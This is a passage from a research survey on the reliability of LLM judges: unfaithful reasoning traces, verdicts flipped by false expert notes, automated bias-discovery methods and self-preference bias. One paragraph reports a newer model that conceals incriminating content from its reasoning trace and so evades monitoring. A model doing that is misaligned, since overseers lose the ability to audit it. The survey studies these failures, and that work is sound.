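An indirect effect shows that the trace helped cause the answer, but not that the trace disclosed where the answer came from. For example, the expert label might lead a judge to look harder for strengths in response B, and the trace might list real strengths that do influence the verdict without mentioning the label. Zaman and Srivastava would call that trace incomplete, and many other researchers would call it unfaithful. The trace is useful evidence of how the judge reached its verdict, but someone diagnosing errors couldn't tell from reading it that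 the label had an influence.

Their other argument for incompleteness is weaker. They sampled up to 128 traces for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ traces would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B with the professor hint, the chance rose to nearly 90% with 16 traces. But a 13% chance per trace would be enough to produce that result, since at least one of 16 traces would then mention the hint 89% of the time. An evaluator usually has only one trace from the run that produced the error, and at that rate it would omit the hint 87% of the time.

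The model that searched for mentions of the hint was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. With a 5% chance of a false alarm per trace, a set of 16 traces would contain at least one 56% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava point out that the curves stayed nearly flat for other kinds of hint in the small models, which is some evidence against a simple buildup of false alarms. They also repeated the ellipsis and forgetting tests on traces that contained none of the hint's wording, and the results held.

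This defense of traces that don't mention a cause doesn't apply to the rationales in the label-swap experiments. The judge wrote those after its verdict, so the label's effect can't have passed through them. They might still have left out the label for lack of space, which an evaluator could check by asking for a longer explanation.

Whether a model mentions a cue also depends on the cue. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), Cornish and Rogers found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A judge that openly discusses one label therefore might not discuss another.

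### Reasoning models as judges in 2026

No published study appears to have used the reasoning models of 2026 as judges, swapped the labels they were shown, and then searched their traces for mentions of those labels. One obstacle is that the traces of closed models aren't public, which is why Hao and colleagues left those models out.

Newer judges still respond to things that shouldn't matter, so we can still test whether their reasoning traces mention those influences. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, twelve bias tests changed an average of 9.7 verdicts per 100 beyond chance for the median LLM judge of 2026, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o.

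*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest available test. Its judges could run code, query databases and inspect files to decide whether an AI agent had completed a task. The researchers added a note to the prompt that falsely described a domain expert's review of the work. The expert's verdict was always the opposite of the one the judge had given without the note. They ran each judge three times with the note and three times without, took the majority verdict in each condition, and counted how many correct verdicts became wrong. The note reversed up to 40% of the correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the task.

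Some of these reversals may be noise, which a second set of runs without the note would measure. In a separate test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a note that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as irrelevant text of equal length, while notes that asserted something had a much larger effect. The assertion seems to matter, not just the extra text.

Brown and colleagues then had another LLM compare each judge's record with and without the note and sort the reversals into three kinds. In *over-trust*, the judge investigates, reaches the right conclusion in its own words, and then defers to the note. In *hallucination*, it invents evidence for the note's verdict. In *under-investigation*, it stops as soon as something seems to support the note. Over-trust accounted for 67% of the reversals for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% for the Claude Opus judge, while the smaller judges' errors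 were spread across all three kinds.

In one example, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been moved correctly but still failed the agent. A reader can spot this error because the findings contradict the verdict, whether or not the judge credits the expert. Invented evidence is harder to detect because the written reasons support the verdict, so the reader has to check them against the database. The label-swap experiment would also require knowing how often the judge names the note as its reason, which these categories don't show.

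The two Claude judges also reversed more verdicts on runs where they investigated for longer. Brown and colleagues take this to mean that more investigation doesn't protect a judge. But difficult cases probably take longer and are easier to get wrong, so difficulty could be a confounder. Varying the number of steps the judge may take on the same case would test this.

More capable models may not write more informative traces. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods besides reading the trace. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and none involved judging responses. A judge may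 have no comparable reason to omit a preference for newer dates from its trace. Still, an evaluator who switches to a newer judge should measure its acknowledgment rate again, using labels known to change its verdicts.

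## Searching for causes nobody has named in advance

A judge's trace may omit the cause of an error, and a test for a known bias, such as length or flattery, detects only that bias. A judge could pass tests for twelve known biases while a thirteenth caused all of its stable errors. This could easily happen with either of the twelve-item lists described earlier, CALM and JudgeBiasBench, since each includes biases that the other leaves out. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that five high-quality reward models still had known problems with length, flattery and overconfidence. It also found new biases involving the styles of particular models and the order of answers.

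Testing a list of possible causes cannot show that the list is complete, so researchers have tried to automate the search for new ones, usually by having an LLM propose them.

### From a proposal to a confirmed cause

Most of these methods use some version of four steps.

1. *Propose features.* An LLM reads pairs of responses, sometimes with the judge's verdicts or explanations, and suggests what might matter.
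2. *Merge duplicates.* "Uses bullets" and "presents points as a list" become one candidate.
3. *Test each candidate on new pairs.* The pairs that suggested a feature can't also confirm it, because some features will fit them by chance.
4. *Confirm the survivors with controlled edits.*

The third step also needs a correction for the number of candidates, as the 31 groups of features in the Bridge study did. A common one is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing an association at least that strong if none really exists. The evaluator sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

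$$p_{(k)} \leq \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha,$$

and accepts the first $k$ features. Under common assumptions, at most a share $\alpha$ of the accepted features will be false on average. With 95 candidates and $\alpha = 0.05$, a single strong candidate needs a p-value below about 0.0005. If there are ten strong candidates, the tenth needs only 0.005.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) applied all four steps to text classifiers, simpler models that assign each text a label. The proposer, GPT-4o, wrote each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false, so nobody had to judge whether a text contained it. In one task, the classifiers decided whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. GPT-4o read examples without their labels and proposed 625 patterns. Merging duplicates and checking the code left 172, and the statistical tests and a final ranking left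 ten. Controlled edits confirmed that the classifier BERT relied on nine of the ten and the classifier RoBERTa on six.

The pattern with the strongest association failed the last step for both classifiers. When the first sentence contained a word like "always" and the second a word like "never", the odds of a contradiction were ten times as high. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. This example only weakly supports that conclusion, because the test had only 27 edited sentence pairs and the average effect, 7.4 percentage points, was larger than the effects of two patterns they confirmed in BERT.

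In their experiment with film reviews, the statistical tests selected 20 patterns, mostly words such as "excellent" and "terrible", and 13 of them occurred often enough to test with edits. None of these 13 had a significant effect on the classifier. The edits had to preserve each review's opinion, so the classifier could still recognize that opinion from the other words. An evaluator who stopped at the third step would have reported 13 causes that the fourth step did not confirm.

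### Searching a judge's mistakes

*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) searches for the causes of an LLM judge's errors, starting from pairs the judge gets wrong. A larger "teacher" model, Qwen2.5-72B, carries out most of the search.

1. *Provoke errors.* The teacher rewrites the worse response in each pair to add a bias drawn at random from the current list, which starts with seven.
2. *Collect explanations.* The judge compares the responses and explains its choice. The program keeps the pairs that the judge gets wrong.
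3. *Ask for deeper explanations.* The judge elaborates on its own mistaken reasoning, which may expose further preferences.
4. *Name the biases.* The teacher reads each misjudged pair with the explanation and proposes the biases involved. It then merges similar proposals and drops those already on the list.
5. *Validate them.* For each candidate, the teacher adds the feature to the worse responses in JudgeBench. If the judge's error rate rises, the candidate joins the list.

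The cycle runs up to four times. Lai and colleagues applied it to seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and validated between 14 biases (for Qwen3-8B) and 48 (for Qwen2.5-1.5B). These included a preference for new or unusual information, and a preference for answers that exactly match a source even when other answers are as good. The edits raised error rates by 6.9 percentage points on average. Adding an extra step that asks for deeper explanations only slightly increased the number of validated biases, from 25 to 27 for one judge and from 43 to 48 for another.

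The validation is much looser than UNMASK's, because any rise in the error rate is enough to pass. If a useless edit changed 20% of the verdicts on JudgeBench's 620 pairs, equally often in each direction, the error rate would typically move by about 1.8 points. Roughly half of all useless edits would then pass, with an average rise of about 1.4 points. The average rises for the seven judges were between 4.5 and 10.8 points, so chance can't explain the overall result, but it could explain many individual items on the lists. Lai and colleagues also measured the rises on the same pairs they had used to select the biases, so the rises look larger than they would on new pairs.

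Some rewrites also turned a wrong answer into a right one. Another model checked a sample and found the same answer in both responses for 6.6% of the original pairs and 8.5% of the edited ones. A candidate that raised the error rate by one or two points might have passed for this reason alone.

Length is a more serious alternative explanation. In a separate test on RewardBench, the set of pairs used for discovery, the edits made the worse responses about 30% longer. Lai and colleagues then shortened the edited responses to about their original length.

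| Worse response | Llama 3.1 8B, errors (%) | Mistral 7B, errors (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 24.9 | 34.7 |
| Edited with a mix of biases | 46.4 | 54.7 |
| The same, cut to length | 27.9 | 36.1 |
| Edited only to be longer | 58.5 | 65.7 |
| The same, cut to length | 24.6 | 29.9 |

Lai and colleagues conclude that length is not the main cause of the increase, because errors stayed slightly above the original rate after cutting. But cutting removed about nine-tenths of the increase. Some of that reduction may be unrelated to length, since a response that stops halfway is less convincing and may have lost the added feature. The last row helps separate these effects because its responses were cut in the same way but lacked the other biases. Compared with them, the mix of biases raised errors by 3.3 points for Llama and 6.2 for Mistral. The biases do seem to have an effect beyond length,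 but it is much smaller than the increase measured on uncut responses.

The number of validated biases also depends as much on the search as on the judge. For Llama 3.1 8B, the original teacher led to 29 validated biases, while two other teachers led to 19 and 9. On another dataset, a single round for Mistral 7B found 12 biases with a quarter of the data, 20 with three-quarters and 27 with all of it. Lai and colleagues report that the list stops growing after a few rounds, but this only means that this teacher has stopped producing new proposals on these pairs.

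Lai and colleagues also used ten of the biases to build a harder test set, JudgeBench-Pro, on which GPT-4o was wrong 74.7% of the time. They had found these biases by searching Qwen2.5-1.5B, so they argue that searching a cheap model can reveal biases in expensive ones. However, they kept only the edited pairs that another model, Qwen3-32B, got wrong whichever answer came first. Many of those pairs may have been hard before the edit. Testing GPT-4o on the unedited versions would show how many of its errors the edits caused. Human annotators reviewed the pairs, but they mainly checked that the two answers differed, which doesn't establish why a judge chose the wrong one.

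### When the explanation omits the cause

BiasScope bases its proposals partly on the judge's own explanations, which may leave out what changed the verdict, as GPT-4o's did when newer dates swayed it. If BiasScope searched such a judge, the teacher might read an explanation about clarity and propose a bias toward clear writing. Making wrong responses clearer could well increase the judge's errors, and the proposal would then pass validation. The preference for newer dates would remain undiscovered, because validation only tests biases that the teacher has proposed.

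The teacher sees the responses as well as the explanation, so it could notice the dates. But it reads one misjudged pair at a time, and any two responses differ in many ways. A preference for newer dates would be easier to spot across 50 pairs in which the judge keeps choosing the response with the later date. Asking the judge for a deeper explanation may not help, because a judge that has given a false reason can elaborate on it.

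The first step also narrows the search. It provokes errors by adding biases already on the list, so many of the misjudged pairs will be examples of known biases. Starting from the judge's natural errors would avoid this but would leave fewer errors to study.

An evaluator can measure what a search misses by planting biases. For example, the evaluator could add dates to the responses, swap the dates to confirm that they change the judge's verdicts, and then run the search without telling the proposer about them. If the search finds only two of ten planted biases, a short list of discoveries is weak evidence of how many natural ones remain.

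### Training an explainer on edited responses

When a reward model writes no explanations, a search has to get its proposed causes elsewhere. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate language model to propose them. Given two responses and which one the reward model scored higher, this model describes what the reward model may have rewarded.

The explainer first learns from explanations written by GPT-4o. It then proposes several features for each pair of responses. For each proposal, another model adds the feature to the lower-scored response and removes it from the higher-scored one. A proposal succeeds if adding the feature raises the score and removing it lowers the score. Further training makes the explainer more likely to produce the kinds of proposals that succeeded.

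In one of the study's examples, the user asks for the solution to $2v - 24 + 26 = 0$, which is $-1$. The higher-scored response works through the problem in steps and gets 24, while the lower-scored one gives 4 with no steps. Both answers are wrong, so correctness can't explain the preference. The explainer proposed that the reward model favored step-by-step explanations. Adding steps to the short response raised its score by 1.3 points, and removing them from the long one lowered its score by 3.6.

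On new pairs for one reward model, the best explainer's proposals passed both edit tests 48.4% of the time, compared with 35.6% for GPT-4o's proposals and 21.1% for a method that chose from a fixed list of attributes. Learning from the edits helped, but more than half of the trained explainer's proposals still failed at least one test. Passing is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the score only has to move in the right direction. If irrelevant edits raised and lowered scores equally often, a quarter of them would pass both tests by chance.

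He and colleagues then looked for biases in a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B. They generated explanations for 50 pairs, filtered them with edits, and grouped those that seemed unrelated to quality into six candidates:

- padding that repeats the same content
- formal or prestigious wording
- restating details from the user's question
- adding related topics that the user didn't ask about
- more assertive wording
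- precise statements of uncertainty, such as "80–90% confidence".

Some of these preferences are familiar, such as those for padding and assertive wording. The last, a preference for uncertainty ranges, is more surprising, because one might expect a judge that rewards confidence to penalize uncertainty. The user might find an accurate range useful, so calling this preference a bias requires checking whether the numbers have any basis. GPT-5.5 helped group and filter the candidates, so the list partly reflects how another model classified biases.

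Fifty pairs are also too few to find rare causes. A random sample of 50 has an 8% chance of missing a feature that appears in 5% of pairs, and a 61% chance of missing one that appears in 1% of pairs.

To test whether the list was useful, He and colleagues added the six features to rejected responses and trained the reward model on the results. Its score on JudgeBiasBench rose from 69.0% to 74.5%, compared with 70.1% after training on the same amount of ordinary preference data. This is good evidence that the targeted examples taught the model something the ordinary data did not. But its accuracy on JudgeBench fell slightly, from 63.5% to 62.2%. Like the repaired judges described earlier, the model became more resistant to particular features without making fewer errors in general.

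### Patterns in RewardBench 2

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied UNMASK to RewardBench 2, a set of preferred and rejected responses for testing reward models. They ran only the proposal and statistical steps, separately on each of its six subsets.

| Subset | Pattern in the response | More common among | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected responses | 6.4 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected responses | 6.1 |
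| Safety | A refusal phrase, when the prompt involves personal information | Preferred responses | 161 |
| Safety | An apology | Preferred responses | 25.5 |
| Math | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Preferred responses | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Markdown headings | Preferred responses | 2.8 |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected responses | 2.0 |
| Precise instructions | None of 95 candidates | – | – |

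The method found length, formatting and refusals without being told to look for them. Ravuru and Srivastava describe these as known reward-model biases, but the experiment used no reward model. The patterns distinguish the benchmark's own preferred responses from its rejected ones. Some are probably part of the task. For example, refusing to reveal personal information may be the correct response, in which case a judge would be correct to favor refusals there.

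The patterns still help someone testing a judge, because they show where a bias could go unnoticed. A judge that automatically favors apologies will do well on the safety subset, while one that favors long responses will do badly on the focus subset. An evaluator looking for the causes of a judge's errors would have to replace the benchmark's labels with the judge's verdicts and run the search again.

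A replicated pattern can also be an accident of the data. In the ties subset, responses that named Harry Potter houses were more likely to be preferred in both the discovery and held-out data. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute this to label noise on one topic. The split, as they describe it, balanced the labels but didn't keep responses to the same question together. Putting all responses to a question in the same half would make such accidents less likely to replicate.

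One possible explanation for the null result on the precise-instruction subset is that the preferred and rejected responses don't differ in surface features. The benchmark's builders may have balanced those features well, or whether a response obeys an instruction may be unrelated to its general form.

The second reading is that they do differ, but in ways that none of the 95 patterns could express. Suppose one user asks for exactly three paragraphs and another asks for exactly five. Three paragraphs is right in the first case and wrong in the second, so a pattern that only counts paragraphs would show no association overall. A useful pattern would check whether the number of paragraphs matches the request. GPT-4o's instructions for RewardBench 2 left out the category of patterns that compare one text with another, although a few of its proposals compared the prompt and response anyway. Tone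 and topic are also hard to capture in a line of code.

Training a flexible classifier on the full text of the responses, without the prompts, would help decide between the two readings. If it could identify preferred responses to new questions better than chance, that would show that preferred responses differ from the others in some way the patterns missed. If it couldn't, the first reading would become more plausible, provided the subset was large enough for the classifier to detect a moderate difference.

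Under either reading, a judge could still be biased on this subset. It could prefer long responses even if length had no relationship to the correct labels, and this preference would cause errors that a search of the labels can't detect.

### Splitting activations into features

The methods described so far can only test features that a model has proposed. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers find features first and name them afterward. The autoencoder takes as input a text's embedding or a model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes the text. A single one of these numbers usually has no clear meaning, because the model represents many properties as overlapping combinations of numbers.

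A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each state from a few active features. If $x$ is the original state, $z$ the list of feature values and $\hat{x}$ the rebuilt state, then

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_d,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $W_e$, $W_d$, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned during training. Training minimizes

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j.$$

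The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many features at once. There may be thousands of features, but only a few are active for any one text.

To name a feature, a person or an LLM reads the texts in which it is most active and describes what they share. A hypothetical feature might be most active when responses end by offering more help. The evaluator checks the name on new responses, then uses the difference in the feature's value between two responses to predict the judge's verdict. The statistical problems are the same as before, including the need to correct for thousands of tests.

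*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva and colleagues, 2025) uses sparse autoencoders to describe human preference data. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) calls this "bottom-up" because the features come from the data before anyone labels them. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *SAFER* (Shi and colleagues, 2025), both cited by He and colleagues, apply sparse autoencoders to reward models themselves.

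Features of a dataset show how responses differ and which differences correlate with people's choices, while features inside a reward model show what the model represents as it processes a response. A reward model may represent an offer of more help without that representation affecting the score, so researchers still need to test whether changing the response or the activations changes the score.

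This approach has the advantage that a feature can predict verdicts before anyone knows what it means. The approach is weakest at naming features. If feature 812 tracks offers of more help, and responses with such offers are also unusually friendly, an LLM might name the feature "friendly tone". An evaluator who then edited the tone would be testing the wrong property.

### Short lists that predict without explaining

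People usually want a list they can read, such as ten principles instead of thousands of features. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) was an early attempt to produce such a list. Constitutional AI trains a model to follow written principles, while the inverse method derives principles that might explain a set of preferences. AI annotators then evaluate those principles.

The principles might not have produced the original choices, even if annotators who followed them reproduced every one. For example, if a judge always picks the response with bullets, and those responses are also better organized, "Prefer the better-organized response" would predict its verdicts.

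RewardExplainer's results show that proposed features can be much better at predicting a reward model's scores than at changing them. With the same explainer and reward model as in the 48.4% result, an LLM could use a proposed feature to identify the higher-scored response 91.6% of the time. So nearly all the proposals described a difference in the right direction, but only about half passed both edits.

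A readable list can also leave out most of the ways responses differ. Wojtowicz and colleagues had an LLM write reasons for choosing each of two options and condense them into named dimensions. For LLM responses, 15 dimensions captured only 6% of the variation in the differences between embeddings. That was 14% of what the best possible 15 directions would have captured, so even those would have captured only about 43%. These figures measure variation in the text, much of which may be irrelevant to a verdict. One dimension would be enough to explain a judge whose verdicts depended only on bullets, even if bullets accounted for 0.1% of the variation.

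How well the listed features predict a judge's verdicts is a better measure of the list. An evaluator can compare their predictions with those of a flexible model trained on the full text of both responses. If the listed features predict 70% of verdicts on new pairs and the flexible model predicts 80%, either the list is missing something or the model that uses it combines the features too simply. If both predict 70%, the list could still be incomplete, because the flexible model may have missed the same cause.

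The proposer may also miss some biases. Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges from different companies repeated one another's errors, and a proposer could share a judge's preferences in the same way. BiasScope's original teacher and four of its seven judges were Qwen models. If they all favor a certain style, the teacher may never propose it as a bias. Using people and proposers from several companies makes this less likely, though they could all still miss the same bias.

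## Why judges favor their own outputs: competing explanations

Researchers have reported since 2023 that LLM judges tend to choose their own responses. Strictly defined, self-preference is only the part of this tendency that response quality doesn't justify. Researchers still disagree about why judges favor their own responses, and the five main explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What we would expect if it were right |
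|---|---|
| The judge's responses are better | Gold labels favor them as often as the judge does |
| The questions are too hard for the judge | The judge chooses other models' wrong answers as often as its own |
| The text is familiar | The preference disappears when both responses are equally predictable to the judge |
| The judge recognizes its own work | Verdicts depend on who the judge takes the author to be |
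| The judge and the response share a style or model family | The preference extends to responses from related models |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. A model's own writing is usually both familiar to it and in its own style, so a result that supports one explanation often supports another.

### Are the judge's own responses better?

A strong model should often choose its own responses, because they are often the best. Gold labels make it possible to correct for this. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), Chen, Wang and colleagues proposed the DBG score, which is the score a judge gives its own responses minus the score that gold judgments give them. The gold judgments were the majority vote of three other language models. If a judge prefers its own response in 70% of pairs and the gold judgments favor that response in 60%, the DBG score is 10 percentage points.

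A difference of this kind can mislead when the judge is simply bad at judging. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split it into two parts:

$$\text{bias} = (1-a)\,u - a\,(1-m).$$

Here $a$ is the share of pairs in which the judge's own response is better, $u$ is the probability that the judge chooses its own response when it is worse, and $m$ is the same probability when it is better. A judge that chooses at random has $u = m = 0.5$. If its own responses are better in 30% of pairs, its measured bias is $0.35 - 0.15 = 0.20$, even though it doesn't favor its own responses. If they are better in 70% of pairs, its measured bias is −0.20.

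*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions, where the gold label comes from an answer key or a program test and doesn't depend on any model's preferences. Stronger models favored their own responses more, and much of that preference was justified. But judges also tended to favor their own responses when these were objectively worse, which better quality can't explain.

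### Comparing a judge's mistakes with other models' mistakes

A judge that can't solve a problem may choose its own wrong answer by guessing, or because the answer sounds convincing. Both could happen with anyone's wrong answer. Roytburg and colleagues test for this with the Evaluator Quality Baseline. They take a question on which the judge's own response is worse than a reference model's, replace the judge's response with another model's response that is also worse than the reference, and ask the judge again. For question $x$, the difference is

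$$d(x) = P_x(\text{own} \succ \text{reference}) - P_x(\text{other} \succ \text{reference}),$$

where each $P_x$ is the probability that the judge chooses the response on the left of the symbol over the one on the right. "Own" is the judge's response and "other" is the one that replaces it. The average of $d(x)$ over all such questions is the self-preference that remains.

In the February example, the judge's own response might be that February 1900 had 29 days, while the reference answer is 28. If the judge has a 0.80 probability of choosing its own response and a 0.75 probability of choosing another model's response with the same error, only the 0.05 difference is due to whose response it is.

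Roytburg and colleagues applied the baseline to 37,448 evaluation pairs, using the set-ups of four earlier papers. On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, leaving 10.4%. (The abstract can be read as giving these figures the other way round.) In 44% of the experiments, the judge showed either no preference for its own responses or a preference against them. The results varied widely between judges and tasks:

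| Judge and task | Probability of choosing its own worse response (%) | Excess over other models' worse responses (points) | Questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65.4 | 23.3 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, general knowledge | 62.0 | 19.3 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 35.5 | 0.3 | 145 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 54.1 | 20.0 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 32.9 | −4.7 | 129 |
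| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2 | −17.8 | 59 |

The 10.4% figure therefore describes a typical judge poorly. A judge that prefers other models' mistakes to its own counts as a reduction of more than 100%, which offsets judges that keep a large bias. On the mathematics problems, the average reduction was 98.8%, but seven of the 11 judges had reductions above 100% and Qwen2.5 72B kept 20.0 of its 54.1 points of bias. The starting figure also counts every wrong vote for the judge's own response as self-preference, including the 50% that a coin toss would produce.

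On news summaries, GPT-4 chose its own worse summary 49% of the time, but chose other models' worse summaries about 67% of the time. GPT-4 may judge its own summaries unusually harshly, or the other summaries may have lost to the reference by a narrower margin, since the baseline matches responses only on whether they lost. Roytburg and colleagues found that a judge's overall win rate was closely related to the average win rate of the comparison models ($r = 0.85$), but that doesn't guarantee a good match on each summary.

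If difficulty fully explained self-preference, letting the judge reason first should reduce it. Chen, Wei and colleagues reported that it did. But when Roytburg and colleagues applied the baseline, they found that reasoning had inconsistent effects, and some Qwen judges showed more self-preference after reasoning.

### When a judge repeats its own mistake

The excess for Qwen2.5 judges on general knowledge rose steadily with model size, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. Larger models make fewer mistakes, so a general lack of ability doesn't explain this well. But a large model may be more confident in its mistakes. If it is sure that 1900 was a leap year, it will choose its own response that February 1900 had 29 days over the correct response of 28, because it agrees with that answer. It will be less likely to choose a response of 30 over the correct one.

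For such a judge, the right comparison is another model's response with the *same* wrong answer. Roytburg and colleagues repeated their analysis using only those responses and reported consistent results, but with larger standard errors. An evaluator can use the same comparison to diagnose a single error. If the judge still chooses wrongly when its own response is replaced by another model's, with the same answer and a similar format, then the judge did not need to have written the response to make the error.

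Repeated mistakes could also explain some of the most striking evidence for self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models judge whether responses met separate yes-or-no criteria. In LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, each criterion was a test that the program had to pass. The study then calculated

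$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share of the judge's own failures that it passes}}{\text{average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}}.$$

GPT-5 wrongly passed 38.0% of its own failed tests but only 1.9% of those failed by unrelated models, a ratio of about 20. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Most other judges had ratios between 1 and 2.5 on this task. On IFEval, where the criteria are simple instructions such as "no commas", most ratios were close to 1.

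A strong model's bugs may be harder to spot than a weak one's. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three groups with enough data. They also compared GPT-5 with one similarly capable model at a time, using only tests that both had failed, and found ratios between 5 and 12.

Another of their results suggests that hard-to-spot bugs still matter. When GPT-5 was one of five judges voting by majority, the panel's ratio for GPT-5's programs was 4.2. Each wrong majority needed at least two judges that hadn't written the program, so GPT-5's self-preference alone can't explain that ratio. Other judges also seem to find GPT-5's failures harder to detect, though not by enough to produce a ratio of 20.

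The rest could come from GPT-5 misreading a problem both when writing the program and when judging it. Restricting the comparison to shared failures doesn't rule this out, because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. A better experiment would have GPT-5 judge other models' programs that contain the same bug.

### Related models and shared style

If a judge favors text for its style, it should also favor other models that write the same way, and models from the same family are likely to do so. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato et al., 2025) reported that judges favored models from their own family, after using third-party judgments to adjust for quality. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie et al., 2026) studied this family effect alone by having no judge assess its own responses. Judges from four model families compared responses from every pair of families, in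 both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments.

Awuni and colleagues tested for family preference by keeping the responses fixed and changing the judge, to see whether Qwen responses did better with the Qwen judge than with the other three. Comparing how often the Qwen judge chose Qwen responses with how often it chose the others would not have isolated family preference, because Qwen's responses were the strongest in this study and any competent judge would choose them often.

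| Family | Win rate with its own judge (%) | Average win rate with other judges (%) | Difference between judges (points) | Own judge's preference over other families (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 | −0.4 |

When the responses are held fixed, Yi's judge favors its own family as much as Qwen's does. The obvious measure, in the last column, makes Qwen look very biased and Yi look impartial, but it mostly tracks the quality of each family's responses, with a correlation of 0.95.

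The corrected measure can also make an impartial judge appear to favor its own family, because every point that a judge gives its own family comes from another family. If the Llama judge were impartial and the other three each gave their own family 6.4 extra points, those three would give Llama responses less support, and Llama would show a difference of about 2.1 points. That is within the margin of error of the 3.4 points it did show. The evidence of family preference is good overall, but weaker for the Llama judge.

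Awuni and colleagues then used a regression to test whether other differences explained the effect. The coefficient for belonging to the same family was 0.270 before any controls, which means the odds of a response winning were 31% higher. It rose to 0.301 after controls for response quality, length, style similarity and several other factors. On a smaller set of pairs with human labels, controlling for those labels raised the coefficient from 0.370 to 0.382. None of the measured differences seems to explain the family effect.

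This doesn't rule out style as a cause, because the study measured style similarity by comparing embeddings, which capture broad resemblance but not specific features such as markdown, lists or hedging. Soumik's judges differed greatly in how strongly they favored markdown. If models from one family both write and reward a particular layout, that preference would appear in the regression as a family effect. Rewriting every response in one format before judging would test this.

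Length is another possible shared habit, but its effect on self-preference isn't consistent. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing physicians, and then each model ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. On average, judges ranked their own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. This gap was smaller for answers that were longer than the model's usual ones, but in simulated consultations with patients, it was larger for longer conversations. Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference for a judge's longest programs (a ratio of 5.3) than for its shortest (0.9).

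### Is familiar text the cause?

A language model assigns a probability to every token it reads, so researchers can measure how predictable it finds a text. The usual measure is perplexity,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right),$$

where $t_1,\dots,t_n$ are the tokens of the text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens each time. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) that judges favor familiar text, and found that they rated low-perplexity responses more highly than people did.

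Awuni and colleagues provide the best support for this among the newer studies. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for responses from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the others, or perplexities of about 2 and 4. When they added this difference in predictability to a regression that already had the main controls, the family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

The researchers are right not to conclude that familiarity causes 61% of the effect. A shared style could make a response both more predictable and more appealing to the judge, in which case predictability would reflect the style rather than cause the preference. Familiarity could also account for more than 61%, because they measured it on only the first 400 characters of each response. When familiarity is measured imperfectly, some of its effect is included in the estimate for the family variable.

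Pombal and colleagues tested the same idea by comparing a judge's own outputs with other models' outputs of similar perplexity. For each of nine open models, they sorted the outputs by perplexity into four equal groups. If familiarity fully explained self-preference, the ratio should be 1 within each group. In the group with the lowest perplexity, it was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, 1.03 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and 0.94 on IFEval, where the margin of error includes 1.

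Familiarity therefore doesn't seem to explain all of the self-preference on LiveCodeBench, while on HealthBench little self-preference remained after accounting for familiarity. But a quarter of all outputs is a broad group, so a judge's own outputs may still have been the most predictable ones in it. The other three groups contained too few of the judge's own outputs to help.

The two studies are compatible. In both, some self-preference remains after accounting for predictability. Familiarity is a promising correlate of self-preference, but showing that it is a cause would require changing how predictable a response is while keeping its quality the same, which neither study did.

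### Does the judge recognize its own work?

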